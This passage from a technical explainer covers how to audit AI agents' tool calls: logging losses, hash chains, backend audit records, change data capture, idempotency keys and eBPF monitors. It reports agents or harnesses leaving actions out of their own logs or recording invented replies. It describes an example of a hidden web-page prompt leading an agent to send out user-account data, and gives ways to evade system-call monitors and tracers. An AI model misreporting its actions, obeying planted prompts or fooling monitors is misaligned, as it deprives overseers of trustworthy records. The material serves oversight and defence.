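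OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for tool calls that automatic instrumentation misses. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, warns that automatic instrumentation for Node.js records HTTP requests and database queries but not MCP tool calls. A trace from a program that relies on it could contain the database query that deleted the orders but not the tool call that led to the query.

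A server can also have tracing code that records nothing. According to FastMCP's *OpenTelemetry*, the toolkit's tracing code is always active but does nothing until the developer adds an OpenTelemetry SDK, the library that collects spans and sends them on. The developer also has to configure the SDK before importing FastMCP, and reversing that order could leave the server without traces.

### Entries lost on the way to storage

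OpenTelemetry's software discards data when it runs out of room, so the log can be missing spans. Losing a few rarely matters to an engineer looking for a slow tool, but one of them might be the record of the deletion an investigator is looking for.

A span usually passes from the SDK to a Collector, a separate program that forwards telemetry to storage. The OpenTelemetry documents *Tracing SDK* and *Resiliency* give most of the defaults for these two stages. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variable Specification* and Python documentation give the limits on attributes.

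| Setting | Default | What the log can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Keep every trace that starts in this program; otherwise follow the caller | Whole traces |
| SDK's span queue | 2,048 spans | New spans, once the queue is full |
| Longest wait between exports | 5 seconds | Waiting spans, if the program crashes |
| Attributes, events and links | 128 of each per span | Anything over the limit |
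| Length of an attribute's value | No limit | Nothing, unless someone sets a limit |
| Collector's queue | Often 1,000 batches | New data, once the queue is full |
| Collector's retries | 5 minutes | Data it has failed to send for that long |

Sampling means keeping only some traces. By default, a server follows the sampling decision of the program that called it, so traces can be dropped even if nobody at the shop asked for sampling. The final `01` in the shop's `traceparent` value meant that the client was keeping the trace. If it had been `00`, an order server on default settings would have recorded no span for the deletion.

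An operator can also choose to keep only a sample of traces, such as one in a hundred. The SDK's sampler decides before the span starts, so it can't keep all the failures because it doesn't yet know which calls will fail. But it does receive the span's name, so an operator could write a rule that always keeps `execute_tool delete_orders`. For destructive tools, this is much better than keeping a random 1%.

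Queues lose data when storage stops responding. A gateway that produces 100 spans a second would fill the SDK's queue in about 20 seconds. The Collector has more room, but an outage longer than five minutes can still leave a gap in the log between ordinary entries. An operator can keep the Collector's queue on disk so that it survives a crash, or put a message queue such as Kafka in front of storage. The Collector also counts the spans it failed to send. An investigator who finds ten minutes without entries should ask for that count before concluding that the agents were idle.

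Crashes are worse for an investigator than random losses because they lose the record of the call that was running when something went wrong. The SDK's built-in processors export only finished spans, so if the agent's program crashes while waiting for `delete_orders`, the span for that call never leaves the machine. The order server's span may survive on another machine, with a parent ID that matches no span in the trace, which suggests a record is missing. A gateway can reduce this problem by saving one entry before it forwards a call and another when the response arrives. Zscaler's two-line format should work this way, so a crash would leave a `[TOOL CALL]` line with no outcome.

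The default size limits will rarely affect a tool span, which has only eight standard attributes. Limits added by the operator or the storage company are a bigger concern. If `delete_orders` returned the order numbers of all 212 deleted orders and the operator had capped values at 1,000 characters, the logged list could well stop halfway through.

### Faults in the logging software

An entry can reach storage and still lack important fields. strawgate's *OTEL*, issue 3886 in FastMCP's GitHub repository, compares the toolkit's spans with OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP. The conventions require `gen_ai.tool.name` for tool calls and `error.type` for failures, but the spans lacked both. The spans also had attributes that aren't in the conventions.

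A search for `gen_ai.tool.name` with the value `delete_orders` would therefore have found nothing, even if agents had called the tool hundreds of times that day. A count of failures based on `error.type` would also have missed failed deletions.

FastMCP 3.3.0, released on May 15, 2026, includes a change by strawgate with the same title, and FastMCP's documentation now lists both attributes. An operator can check an installed version by making a tool fail on purpose and looking at the span. Upgrading doesn't repair spans that an older version already stored.

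FastMCP's current spans can still mislead a reader who doesn't know the toolkit. When a FastMCP server includes another server, one call produces three `tools/call` spans. In the documentation's example, two are named `weather_forecast` and the third is named `get_weather`. Despite its name, the attribute `enduser.id` holds the client ID from the access token, which normally identifies a program rather than a person.

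*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, fails to record some model replies. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends more, the harness refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. It refused replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The refused calls never ran, so the record isn't missing any changes, but it leaves out what the model tried to do and shows no sign of the omission.

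Across the five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. The researchers could identify the 33 only because they had kept a second log outside the harness.

### Hash chains and signatures

People can also change a log on purpose. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash, or fingerprint, covers both the entry and the hash before it:

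```text
h1 = H(start value, entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

If someone edits the cutoff date in entry 2, the stored `h2` no longer matches. They can recompute `h2`, but then `h3` and every later hash are wrong until they recompute those too. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, each row also has a sequence number, so a checking program can tell a missing row from an altered one.

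Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute its hash chain. Deleting entries from the end is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, points out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If an administrator deletes the last 40 entries, the rest will still pass the check. To detect this, someone has to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries where the administrator can't change them. That copy protects only the entries that existed when its holder received it.

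A digital signature adds evidence of which key signed an entry, and so some evidence of who produced it. Someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't produce a new valid signature. But if the gateway holds the key, anyone who controls the gateway can sign whatever they like.

Neither method tests whether an entry was true when the program wrote it. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and then making aider keep false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring agents' records in a blockchain, also says that an anchored record doesn't automatically prove authorship, authorization, truthfulness or correctness.

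A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has removed an entry since the last checkpoint. It can't show that every action the agent took has an entry, because a call that nobody recorded leaves the chain intact. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, explicitly excludes completeness as a goal because the recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it. *Mandato* (2026) promises that an auditor can verify both completeness and integrity without trusting the operator, which is reasonable if completeness means only that no entry has been removed since the last checkpoint.

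Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records, fewer than either model, and 10% of the originals.

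Using a program to compare two logs worked far better. The second log, which the harness could not write to, recorded every message to and from the model, every process the agent's software started, and every file it changed. The researchers fixed the rules before the runs with GPT-5.5, and in those runs the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so logs from a week of work by many agents might be harder to reconcile.

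A log's value as evidence depends heavily on who controls it. In an audit of 16 agent frameworks, Dai and colleagues found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. A gateway can supply a second log if a different team runs the gateway and the agent can't write to the log. A company can then compare this log with the harness's record to catch calls missing from either one. If the same administrator can edit both, agreement between them is much weaker evidence.

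### Private data in the log

Storing full arguments and responses helps an investigator, but it can also put sensitive data in the log. AuthZed describes an agent that summarizes support tickets while a gateway copies every ticket into the company's central log. One ticket contains a credit card number, and the company later has to remove it from gigabytes of records that it designed to be permanent. AuthZed also warns that tool output can contain instructions planted by an attacker, which is a particular worry if a company uses an AI system to review its logs.

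AuthZed, which sells software for permission checks, recommends recording the check instead: who asked, for which resource, and whether the system allowed it. This avoids storing most private data, but it also leaves out what the tool did. The check happens before the tool runs, so its record would be the same whether `delete_orders` deleted 212 orders, deleted none or crashed.

There are several ways to keep more of the evidence:

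| Method | What stays in the log | What an investigator can recover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | A mask in place of the value | Nothing | The rules miss some secrets and hide some harmless values |
| Encryption | The encrypted value | The full value, with the key | A stolen key exposes everything it protects |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the value | Confirmation of a value that someone else supplies | Useless if nobody kept the value |
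| Separate storage | A reference | The full value, with access to the other store | Someone can delete or change the value there |

Redaction is the safest choice for passwords and access tokens, which an investigator almost never needs to read. Redacting other data can destroy evidence that nobody can recover after an incident.

Encryption keeps the data and makes later deletion easier than AuthZed's example suggests. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash chain covers a fingerprint of the content rather than the encrypted content, so the operator can erase old arguments and responses without breaking the chain. Each erasure adds its own entry. An auditor can still check that a call took place and whether the system allowed it.

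*Mandato* stores hashes in place of sensitive arguments. If a customer later produces the original value, an auditor can hash it and compare the result with the log. A plain hash is poor protection for something like a date, because a reader can hash every possible date until one matches. Hashing each argument together with a secret random value prevents this, but someone must then keep the random values.

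In OpenTelemetry's design for separate storage, the code that uploads the model's messages should run whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The messages could therefore survive even if the trace is lost, though no span would then point to them. It would be sensible to keep a hash of the content in the main log, so that a reader can tell whether someone has changed the stored copy.

The arguments in the shop's deletion call are only a status and a date, so there is little reason to hide them. The response would need more care if it listed customers' names and addresses. Encrypting that list or storing it separately would make more sense than redacting it, because an investigator would need it to find the nine customers.

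### What a missing entry shows

If the orders had disappeared and the gateway's log had no `delete_orders` entry for that day, the agent might never have made the call, though it could still have deleted the orders with a script. Or it might have made the call, and the Collector dropped the entry or an administrator removed it.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove a general version of this problem. In one history, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval. In a second, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same answer for both. If that answer is that every email had approval, it is wrong for the second history. Signing the log doesn't help, because both logs have valid signatures.

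The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent logs are accurate. In practice, the agent's side may also invent actions, and independent logs may contain errors. The proof still explains why a claim is easier to refute than to support. A single unapproved email refutes "a person approves every email", but supporting that claim requires a record that would have shown any unapproved email and was written by someone other than the agent or the team that runs it.

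A missing entry can count as evidence if the log is known to be complete for the period. In one invented case from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway records a delivery, but the authorization server's log has no approval for it. If that log is complete, the email broke the approval rule. In another case, the server lost an hour of its log while the company was moving data. The approval is also missing, but Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting a violation would be a mistake because the approval may have been in the lost hour.

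For the shop, the lack of a `delete_orders` entry would be strong evidence that the agent didn't call the tool if:

- the order server accepts calls only from the gateway;
- the gateway saves each entry before forwarding the call, and refuses the call if it can't save the entry;
- the log still covers that day, and its latest hash and number of entries match a copy that someone else holds.

Even then, the agent might have deleted the orders with a different tool. A `run_command` call could have run a script that deleted them through a direct database connection. A call to delete a customer's account could have removed that customer's orders through the same kind of database rule that removed the shipments. An investigator who searches the log only for `delete_orders` would miss both.

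## How can the changed system report the effect of a call?

Even a complete log of the shop's deletion would contain only a filter and a count of 212. Anything more has to come from the order system itself. Commonly, the tool returns a fuller response, someone queries the data before and after the call, or an investigator uses records that the database or cloud provider keeps. Another common method is an idempotency key, which lets a client repeat a call without repeating the change.

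The deletion had three surprises: nine of the orders belonged to customers, 640 shipment records disappeared too, and the search index was out of date for ten minutes. The methods differ in which of these they can reveal:

| Method | Nine customers' orders | 640 shipment records | Outdated search index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller response | Yes, if it gives each order's customer | Only if the developer thought of them | No |
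| Query before and after | Yes, if the query looks for customers | Yes, if someone checks shipments | Yes, if someone checks the index in time |
| Database change records | Yes, if they include the old rows | Usually | Only alongside the index's own records |
| Idempotency key | No | No | No |

### A response that carries the effect

The cheapest method is to change what `delete_orders` returns. Some databases can return the rows that a command deletes, so the tool doesn't need a separate query to find them:

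```sql
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE status = 'test' AND created_at < '2026-04-01'
RETURNING id, customer_id, version;
```

The tool could then pass the list on. Here are two of its 212 entries:

```json
{"ok": true, "deleted": 212,
 "orders": [
   {"id": 50117, "customer": null, "version": 1},
   {"id": 50342, "customer": "C-2209", "version": 4}]}
```

Nine entries would have a customer number, so anyone reading the log could find the customers' orders quickly. The model would have received the same list before writing its report, so it might not have told the employee that customer orders were unaffected.

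The version number goes up each time someone changes an order. If the agent had looked at order 50342 a few seconds earlier and found version 3, the reader would know that someone had changed the order in between. A tool that edits records should return the version and values from before and after the edit. If a tool sets a price to $20 and also returns the old price, the log shows whether the call changed the price.

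Google's *Criteria-based delete*, part of its guidance on designing programming interfaces, covers tools very like this one. It advises most services not to offer deletion by filter, because callers can easily lose a lot of data by accident. A service that does offer it must include a setting called `force`. Unless the caller turns `force` on, the service deletes nothing and returns a count of the matching items and a sample of their names.

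Google suggests a sample of about 100. A random sample of 100 from the shop's 212 orders would include about four of the customers' orders on average, with a 99.7% chance of including at least one. But the sample contains only names, so the employee would have to open some of the orders to notice the problem.

The preview is also more informative than the response to the real deletion. With `force` on, the service returns a count without names, and Google allows the count to be an estimate. An investigator would therefore want the preview in the log too, although the set of matching orders can change between the two calls. Manning's *Criteria-based deletion*, a chapter on this kind of tool, lists keeping the matching set consistent among the problems a designer must address.

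A preview setting may not work, so it's safer to test it on unimportant data before relying on it. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for a call that deletes records of user activity, warns that the call doesn't support `force` yet. A developer who left `force` off, expecting a preview, would permanently delete the records.

A good response can also show whether a record was hidden or erased, which a count alone can't do. Under Google's *Soft delete*, a service that only marks an item as deleted should return the updated item instead of an empty message. The item should have fields for when it was deleted and when it will be permanently removed.

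The main drawback is size. A list of 212 orders is manageable, but a list of 100,000 would fill the model's context and the log, so the tool would have to save it elsewhere and return a reference. The list may also contain personal data.

The main weakness is that the tool still writes the response. The `RETURNING` list comes from the database, so it is better evidence than a count the tool worked out beforehand, but the developer decides what to ask for and can still choose wrongly. The list also covers only the orders table. A developer who didn't know that the database deletes shipments along with orders would have had no reason to report the deleted shipments.

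In some products, a field named `effects` describes what a tool does in general, not what one call changed. In StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), a vendor's announcement, each action has one or more of five declared effects: read, write, delete, search and execute. The software uses them to fill in hints such as `destructiveHint`, which also describe the tool in general.

### Reading the state back

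A read-back is a separate query after the call that checks the state the call was meant to produce. To find unintended changes as well, someone has to run the same queries before the call. For the shop, the procedure would be:

1. Save a list of the orders that match the filter, and count the customers' orders and the shipments.
2. Run `delete_orders` and wait for it to finish.
3. Repeat the queries through a connection that doesn't use the order tool.
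4. Compare the results.

With invented totals, the comparison might look like this:

| Query | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Test orders from before April | 212 | 0 |
| All test orders | 340 | 128 |
| Orders with a customer number | 18,406 | 18,397 |
| Shipment records | 52,300 | 51,660 |

The first row is the obvious one to check, and it looks right because it shows that no matching orders remain, which is what the employee asked for. The customers' orders appear only in the third row, because that query used the customer number instead of the faulty `test` status. The missing shipments are detected only if somebody thought to count shipments.

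The read-back should be independent of the tool that made the change. Suppose someone mistakenly connected the order server to a copy of the database. `delete_orders` would delete the orders from the copy, and `list_orders` would no longer return them, but the real database would still have all of them. A direct query to the real database would reveal the error.

Boson Protocol, whose tools handle sales on a blockchain, tells developers to read the state again before they retry a call that failed or timed out. Its example code counts a buyer's purchases before making a new one, so that a later count can show whether the purchase went through. This is sensible, but the code also reads the purchases through MCP, so a fault in the server could affect both the purchase and the check. The count would also go up if the same buyer made another purchase in the meantime, even if the purchase being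 checked had failed.

A read-back can easily happen too early. Many large databases have replicas, which are read-only copies that receive each change slightly later than the main database. If a replica is five seconds behind, a query to it two seconds after the deletion would still find all 212 orders. The agent might then report a failure or try again. Querying the main database avoids this but adds load to it. If the tool had only queued the deletion, even the main database would still have the orders.

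If the read-back happens too late, other people's changes can hide the loss. If ten customers had placed orders while the checks were running, the number of customers' orders would have risen from 18,406 to 18,407. Comparing lists of order numbers is safer, because nine numbers would be missing from the second list however many new ones it contained. This still wouldn't prove that the agent's call removed them.

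The checker also needs to know where to look. They would find the outdated search index only by querying it before the next scheduled copy, and they would need to know about the copying job to interpret the result correctly.

Each read-back requires extra queries and some storage, and the program that runs it needs permission to read the data. A gateway could run read-backs automatically after certain calls, but somebody would have to write the queries for each tool.

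### The backend's own records

Cloud services and databases often keep their own logs. The tool's developer doesn't write these logs, so they are a useful check on the tool's response. However, many of them record another request and response, one step closer to the data.

The documentation for three widely used systems lists what each one stores. The documents are *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* for AWS, Amazon's cloud; *AuditLog* for Google Cloud; and *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines.

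| Record | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | The parameters | What the service returned, if anything, for calls that make changes |
| Kubernetes audit log | The object as the client sent it | The object as the server returned it |
| Google Cloud audit log | Some or all of the request | Some or all of the response, and the state before a successful change |

When someone starts a group of virtual machines, **AWS CloudTrail** records a response that lists each machine and its state. But some other calls that make changes return nothing, so their response field is `null`. CloudTrail also normally leaves out responses larger than 100 KB, so a long list of changed items might be missing.

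The tool's code can record the request ID that AWS returns for each tool call, so that an investigator can search CloudTrail for the matching entry. That entry may not be there yet, because CloudTrail can deliver events late. CloudTrail also sometimes adds a correction afterwards. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* says that events don't appear in any specific order.

The changed system's log may lack the most relevant entries. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, CloudTrail doesn't by default log operations on individual items, such as deleting a file from Amazon's S3 storage or an item from its DynamoDB database, and AWS charges extra to log them. If an agent deleted 212 files from S3 through a tool, a company with the default settings would have no CloudTrail record of the deletions.

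Kubernetes can show how the server changed a request. Its audit log stores the object in the request, before the server fills in default values or applies the cluster's rules, and the object in the response afterwards. Comparing the two shows which settings the client chose and which the server added, information that a tool-call log usually lacks.

The returned object still isn't the call's final effect. One request in Kubernetes' *Auditing* sets a job's `parallelism`, the number of copies that run at once, to 0. The response would contain the new setting, but the copies already running might take a while to stop. The cluster's own software makes such follow-up changes through separate requests with their own audit IDs, so searching for the first request's ID won't find them.

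A Kubernetes administrator has to choose how much the audit log records. At the `Metadata` level, it records the user, time and type of action, but not the request or response object. `Request` adds the request object, and `RequestResponse` adds both. Without a policy file, Kubernetes logs no audit events. When it sends events to another system, by default it drops new ones if its 10,000-event buffer is full.

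**Google Cloud** comes closest to recording the change itself. When an operation succeeds, its `resourceOriginalState` field holds the old values of whatever changed, except those that appear elsewhere in the entry. These and the new values in the request can together show the state before and after the change. But Google Cloud says the request and response fields should never contain user-generated data such as file contents, so this works better for a server's settings than for a customer's document.

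Google Cloud also runs MCP servers for its own services, and those servers write audit logs. Their data access logs are off by default because they can be very large. The general audit log format has a `callerAgent` field for calls made by agents, but the field's contents are not yet defined.

A trace that continues from the tool call into the database is another option. Dotis (2026), in *MCP got an update, and OTel got a promotion*, gives a hypothetical trace of a slow order lookup. It includes the database query and the number of rows the database searched, which is enough to find the cause of the delay. For a deletion, a trace like this might contain:

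```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = ? AND created_at < ?
```

The question marks stand for values that the trace doesn't include. This line confirms that the tool sent a deletion command, but it has less detail than the original tool call and doesn't identify any deleted order.

**Change data capture** does identify the orders. Many databases write every change to an internal log so they can recover from a crash or update replicas. Change data capture turns that log into a stream of records, typically one for each row added, edited or deleted. The records describe what happened to the data, whichever tool or person caused it.

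These records normally don't contain a tool call's identifier, so the tool has to add it. One way is to save the identifiers in the same transaction as the deletion:

```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO tool_calls (trace_id, call_id)
VALUES ('7c1e5a90b3d24f6e8a1b2c3d4e5f6071', 'call_8Hq2');
DELETE FROM orders
WHERE status = 'test' AND created_at < '2026-04-01';
COMMIT;
```

The captured changes then share a transaction number. Simplified, a few of them might be:

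```text
09:14:03  tx 88120  insert  tool_calls  call_8Hq2
09:14:03  tx 88120  delete  orders      50342  customer C-2209
09:14:03  tx 88120  delete  shipments   91007  order 50342
```

The full list would include 212 deleted orders and 640 deleted shipments, all tied to `call_8Hq2`. An investigator wouldn't need to know about the cascade rule in advance, because the shipments would be in the list. Of the four methods, this is the best at finding changes that nobody expected.

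The list of changes depends heavily on the database and its settings. Older versions of MySQL, for example, left cascaded deletions out of the log that change capture reads. Some databases record only the identifier of a deleted row unless they are set to record the rest, so the list would include order 50342 but not its customer. The shop could find out what its database records by deleting one order that has a shipment.

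Change capture also covers only the database. The search index is a separate system, and its scheduled job has no information about which tool call caused a change. An investigator would have to compare the time of the deletion with the index's own records to discover that the index was ten minutes out of date. The change stream contains everyone's changes and includes customers' personal data, so storing it for months can be expensive and requires strict access rules.

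### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key deals with a narrower problem, which is a call that gets no response. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, describe how a client can safely repeat such a call:

1. The client generates a unique key, saves it, and sends it with the call.
2. The server has not received this key before, so it does the work and saves the key with its response.
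3. If the response doesn't arrive, the client repeats the call with the same arguments and the same key.
4. The server recognizes the key and returns the saved response without doing the work again.

The shop's log might then contain:

```text
09:14:03  delete_orders  id 7  key 51f0  -> no response
09:14:35  delete_orders  id 8  key 51f0  -> {"ok":true,"deleted":212}
```

Without a key, the second response might have been the ambiguous `"deleted": 0`. With the key, there was one deletion of 212 orders, though the log doesn't show which call made it unless the server marks repeated responses. The key also prevents the second call from deleting an order that the checkout page mislabeled between the two calls.

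The server has to save the key and make the change together. In a conference talk about MCP, Munjal recommends putting both in one database transaction. Otherwise the server could crash after issuing a refund but before saving the key, and the retry would issue a second refund.

Under the draft by Jena and colleagues, a server should return the HTTP error 409 if the first request is still running. A reader might easily mistake this for a failed deletion when the deletion is still in progress. If the client reuses a key with different contents, the server should return error 422.

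Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how the payments company handles retried requests in two versions of its interface. In the first version, Stripe saves the response, even if it is a server error, and returns it to every retry. A repeated error doesn't show how much of the work Stripe completed. In the second version, a retry makes Stripe try to finish work that failed partway through, and the client gets an updated response.

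Keys also expire. In the first version of its API, Stripe can delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats any later request with that key as new. An investigator who repeated a week-old refund request to see its saved response could therefore issue another refund.

A service can also report the outcome without a request from the client. Adyen, another payments company, recommends webhooks, which are messages that a service sends to a customer's server when something happens. A webhook confirming a refund would be good evidence that the refund went through, even if the tool never received a response.

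For an agent, the harness should generate the key, because the model might invent a new one for the retry, and the server would then treat the retry as a separate request. If a tool asks the user a question, the server should not save that question as the response for the key. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that the client resumes the work by sending the call again, so a server that had saved the question would keep returning it and never delete anything.

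A key can show whether the shop's deletion ran, but it recovers only the response the tool would have sent the first time. That response would contain the count of 212 and nothing about customers, shipments or the search index.

### Where the standards stand

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet have a standard way for tools to report what a call changed. Since the July 2026 version, `structuredContent` can hold any JSON value, so a tool can return a plain list of changed orders. But each developer chooses the field names, so software written to read `orders` from one tool won't find changes that another tool reports under `removed_items`.

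Annotations on tool responses might eventually help. Whether to add them is listed as an open question in the charter of the Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group. The group can only recommend changes, and any protocol change has to go through a separate proposal process.

The proposals so far mostly address other risks. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a draft by Sam Morrow of GitHub that would add annotations to responses, including one for how sensitive the returned data is. That could help a client stop an agent from sending private data to an outsider, but it wouldn't identify the orders that a call deleted. Another idea, `reversibleHint`, would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently, but like the existing hints, it would describe the tool in general rather than a particular call.

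Idempotency keys are more established outside MCP. The draft by Jena and colleagues was still unfinished in October 2026, but it lists many companies that already use them. Stripe and Adyen use a header named `Idempotency-Key`, PayPal uses its own header, and Square puts the key in the request body.

MCP has a hint for tools that are safe to repeat, but MarlzRana (2026) pointed out that it had no standard way to send such a tool a key. *wip*, a proposed protocol change that is now closed, would have added an `idempotencyKey` parameter to tool calls. A developer can still add the key as an ordinary argument, but a general-purpose client won't know to send the same value again after a timeout.

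In the meantime, a company that runs its own servers can set its own format. Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests testing new annotations in `_meta`, under a name that includes the company's domain, before proposing them as a standard. The shop could do the same with its tool responses and list the number of each changed order under the same key in every result. Clients from other companies would ignore the key, but the shop's gateway could log it and its investigators could search for it.

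## How can a logged call be matched to activity in the operating system?

A database can return the rows that a command deleted, but the logged call that ran `cleanup.py` returned only an exit code and the word "done". Suppose that script tidied up the shop's old export files, and the log has more exact times:

```text
09:20:11.200  run_command  {"command": "python cleanup.py"}
09:20:11.245               -> {"exit_code": 0, "output": "done"}
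```

The script ran on the agent's own machine, where the operating system carried out every change the script made. A program that records the operating system's activity could therefore list the files the script deleted. The hard part is working out which recorded activity belongs to this call.

### Two records with no shared identifier

An operating system runs each program as a process and gives the process a number. When a process needs to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine, it asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call. A monitor on the shop's machine might record:

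```text
09:20:11.210  process 4127  starts   python cleanup.py  (parent 4101)
09:20:11.214  process 4127  deletes  /srv/exports/march.csv
09:20:11.226  process 4127  exits
09:20:11.228  process 4133  starts   python cleanup.py  (parent 3980)
09:20:11.231  process 4133  deletes  /srv/exports/april.csv
```

Only process 4127 came from the logged call. The other came from a test runner that the agent had started ten minutes earlier and left in the background. After each test, the runner runs a separate script that is also named `cleanup.py`. The tool-call log records the agent and the command but not the process number. The monitor records process numbers but doesn't link them to an agent or a call. A reader who picks the wrong process will conclude that the logged command deleted `april.csv`.

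The parent process number would match the activity to this call if someone had recorded that the harness started process 4101 for it. The log entry doesn't include the number 4101, and none of OpenTelemetry's eight attributes for a tool span would hold it.

Wong and Chen (2026) argue in *ExecWeave* that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown", because it can lead readers of the record to blame one agent for what another did. Those readers may have no reason to doubt the attribution.

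### Recording activity with eBPF

Most of the monitors built for agents use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel. The kernel checks that each program will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. The administrator then attaches the program to an event, such as a process starting, and the kernel runs it each time that event happens. The agent's software needs no changes. By default, only privileged users can load such programs, so an ordinary agent process can't replace them.

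An older method is `strace`, which follows a process and its children and records their system calls. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) rates this approach as inefficient because each event requires switching between the kernel and an ordinary program. It is also easier to block, because a process can have only one tracer at a time and a malicious process can take that role first.

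The kernel's record can also be wrong. Many system calls pass the kernel a pointer to a filename in the process's memory. If a monitor reads the name when the call begins, the process can swap it before the kernel reads it, so the monitor records a harmless file while the kernel opens a different one. Houssel and colleagues count 282 Linux system calls, out of 407, that take a pointer of this kind. Some eBPF programs avoid the problem by attaching at a later point, after the kernel has copied the name. An attacker who controls the agent's software might make this swap, but an agent won't make it by accident.

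### Matching by lineage, time and arguments

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that matches what the model asked for with what the machine then did. It works in four steps:

1. One set of eBPF probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's network traffic. The probes copy each message to the model before encryption and each response after decryption, so AgentSight obtains the model's request to run `python cleanup.py`.
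2. Other probes record system activity, including new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel drops events from outside the agent's process tree, which consists of the agent's process and all its descendants.
3. An ordinary program joins the two streams using three signals. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the activity came soon after the model's response (within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether a filename, address or command in the response also appears in the system call.
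4. A second language model reads the joined trace and writes an assessment of it.

In the main test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led to a web page, where a hidden prompt made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the sequence from fetching the page to sending the file. It merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score.

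Cutting 521 events to 37 makes a trace much easier to read, but it doesn't measure how many of the links were right. Zheng and colleagues overstate the case when they say that the three signals together can definitively establish cause. In the shop's example, both processes descend from the agent, start within 30 milliseconds of the logged call, and have the same command line, so the three signals fit either process.

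The added delay was small. Each task ran three times with AgentSight and three times without it:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

AgentSight's coverage depends on the agent. According to the tool's current documentation, eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, live eBPF capture requires Linux and administrator rights. Some agents, including Claude Code, have the encryption library built into their program file, so AgentSight has to find it there before it can attach a probe. AgentSight can't trace Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through eBPF, so it reads the session files that the editor saves instead. This loses much of the benefit, because those files are the agent software's own record.

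### Linking only when one process fits

ExecWeave takes a more cautious approach. It keeps four kinds of evidence apart: reports from the agent's software, records from a gateway in front of the model, records from the program running the model, and observations of the operating system. It combines them in a graph, but each connection in the graph keeps a note of where it came from. Each finding then gets a grade:

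| Grade | Evidence behind the finding |
|---|---|
| A | A system call that the monitor tied to a process and marked as causal |
| B | A process found by periodic checks, also marked as causal |
| C | Activity seen during the session, or a connection marked as not causal |
| D | A connection that software inferred |
| U | Missing or unclassified evidence |

A finding takes the weakest grade among the connections it relies on. The grades describe how ExecWeave obtained the evidence, not how serious the incident is, so a finding about a serious incident can have a D.

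An optional part of ExecWeave links commands to processes. It searches forward from the time of the logged command for up to three seconds, stopping early if the call returns or the agent issues another command. It collects every process whose program name or arguments match the command. If exactly one process matches, ExecWeave adds a link and marks it as inferred and not causal, so any finding that depends on the link is graded D at best. If two or more match, it adds no link, even when one looks like a better match.

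With the complete record above, ExecWeave would find processes 4127 and 4133 and leave the call unlinked. That is correct, because nothing in the command distinguishes the two processes.

The rule fails when the monitor misses the right process. ExecWeave's portable collector, which works on Linux, macOS and Windows, doesn't record every process as it starts. It takes a list of running processes at intervals. Suppose it does so every 100 milliseconds:

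1. At 09:20:11.130, neither process exists yet.
2. Process 4127 starts at .210, deletes `march.csv`, and exits at .226.
3. Process 4133 starts at .228.
4. At .230, the collector takes its next list, which includes 4133 but not 4127.
5. The call returns at .245 and the search ends with one candidate, so ExecWeave links the agent's command to process 4133.

A reader would then wrongly attribute the actions of the test runner's script to the command. Wong and Chen tested this case with made-up records. They removed the true process, left one false match, and found that the rule can produce the wrong link. Refusing to choose between two candidates doesn't prevent this error if the collector recorded only one of them.

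Misses like this are common for short commands. Wong and Chen started processes of known length and ran each combination 30 times:

| Approximate length of process | Time between checks | Runs in which the collector found it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
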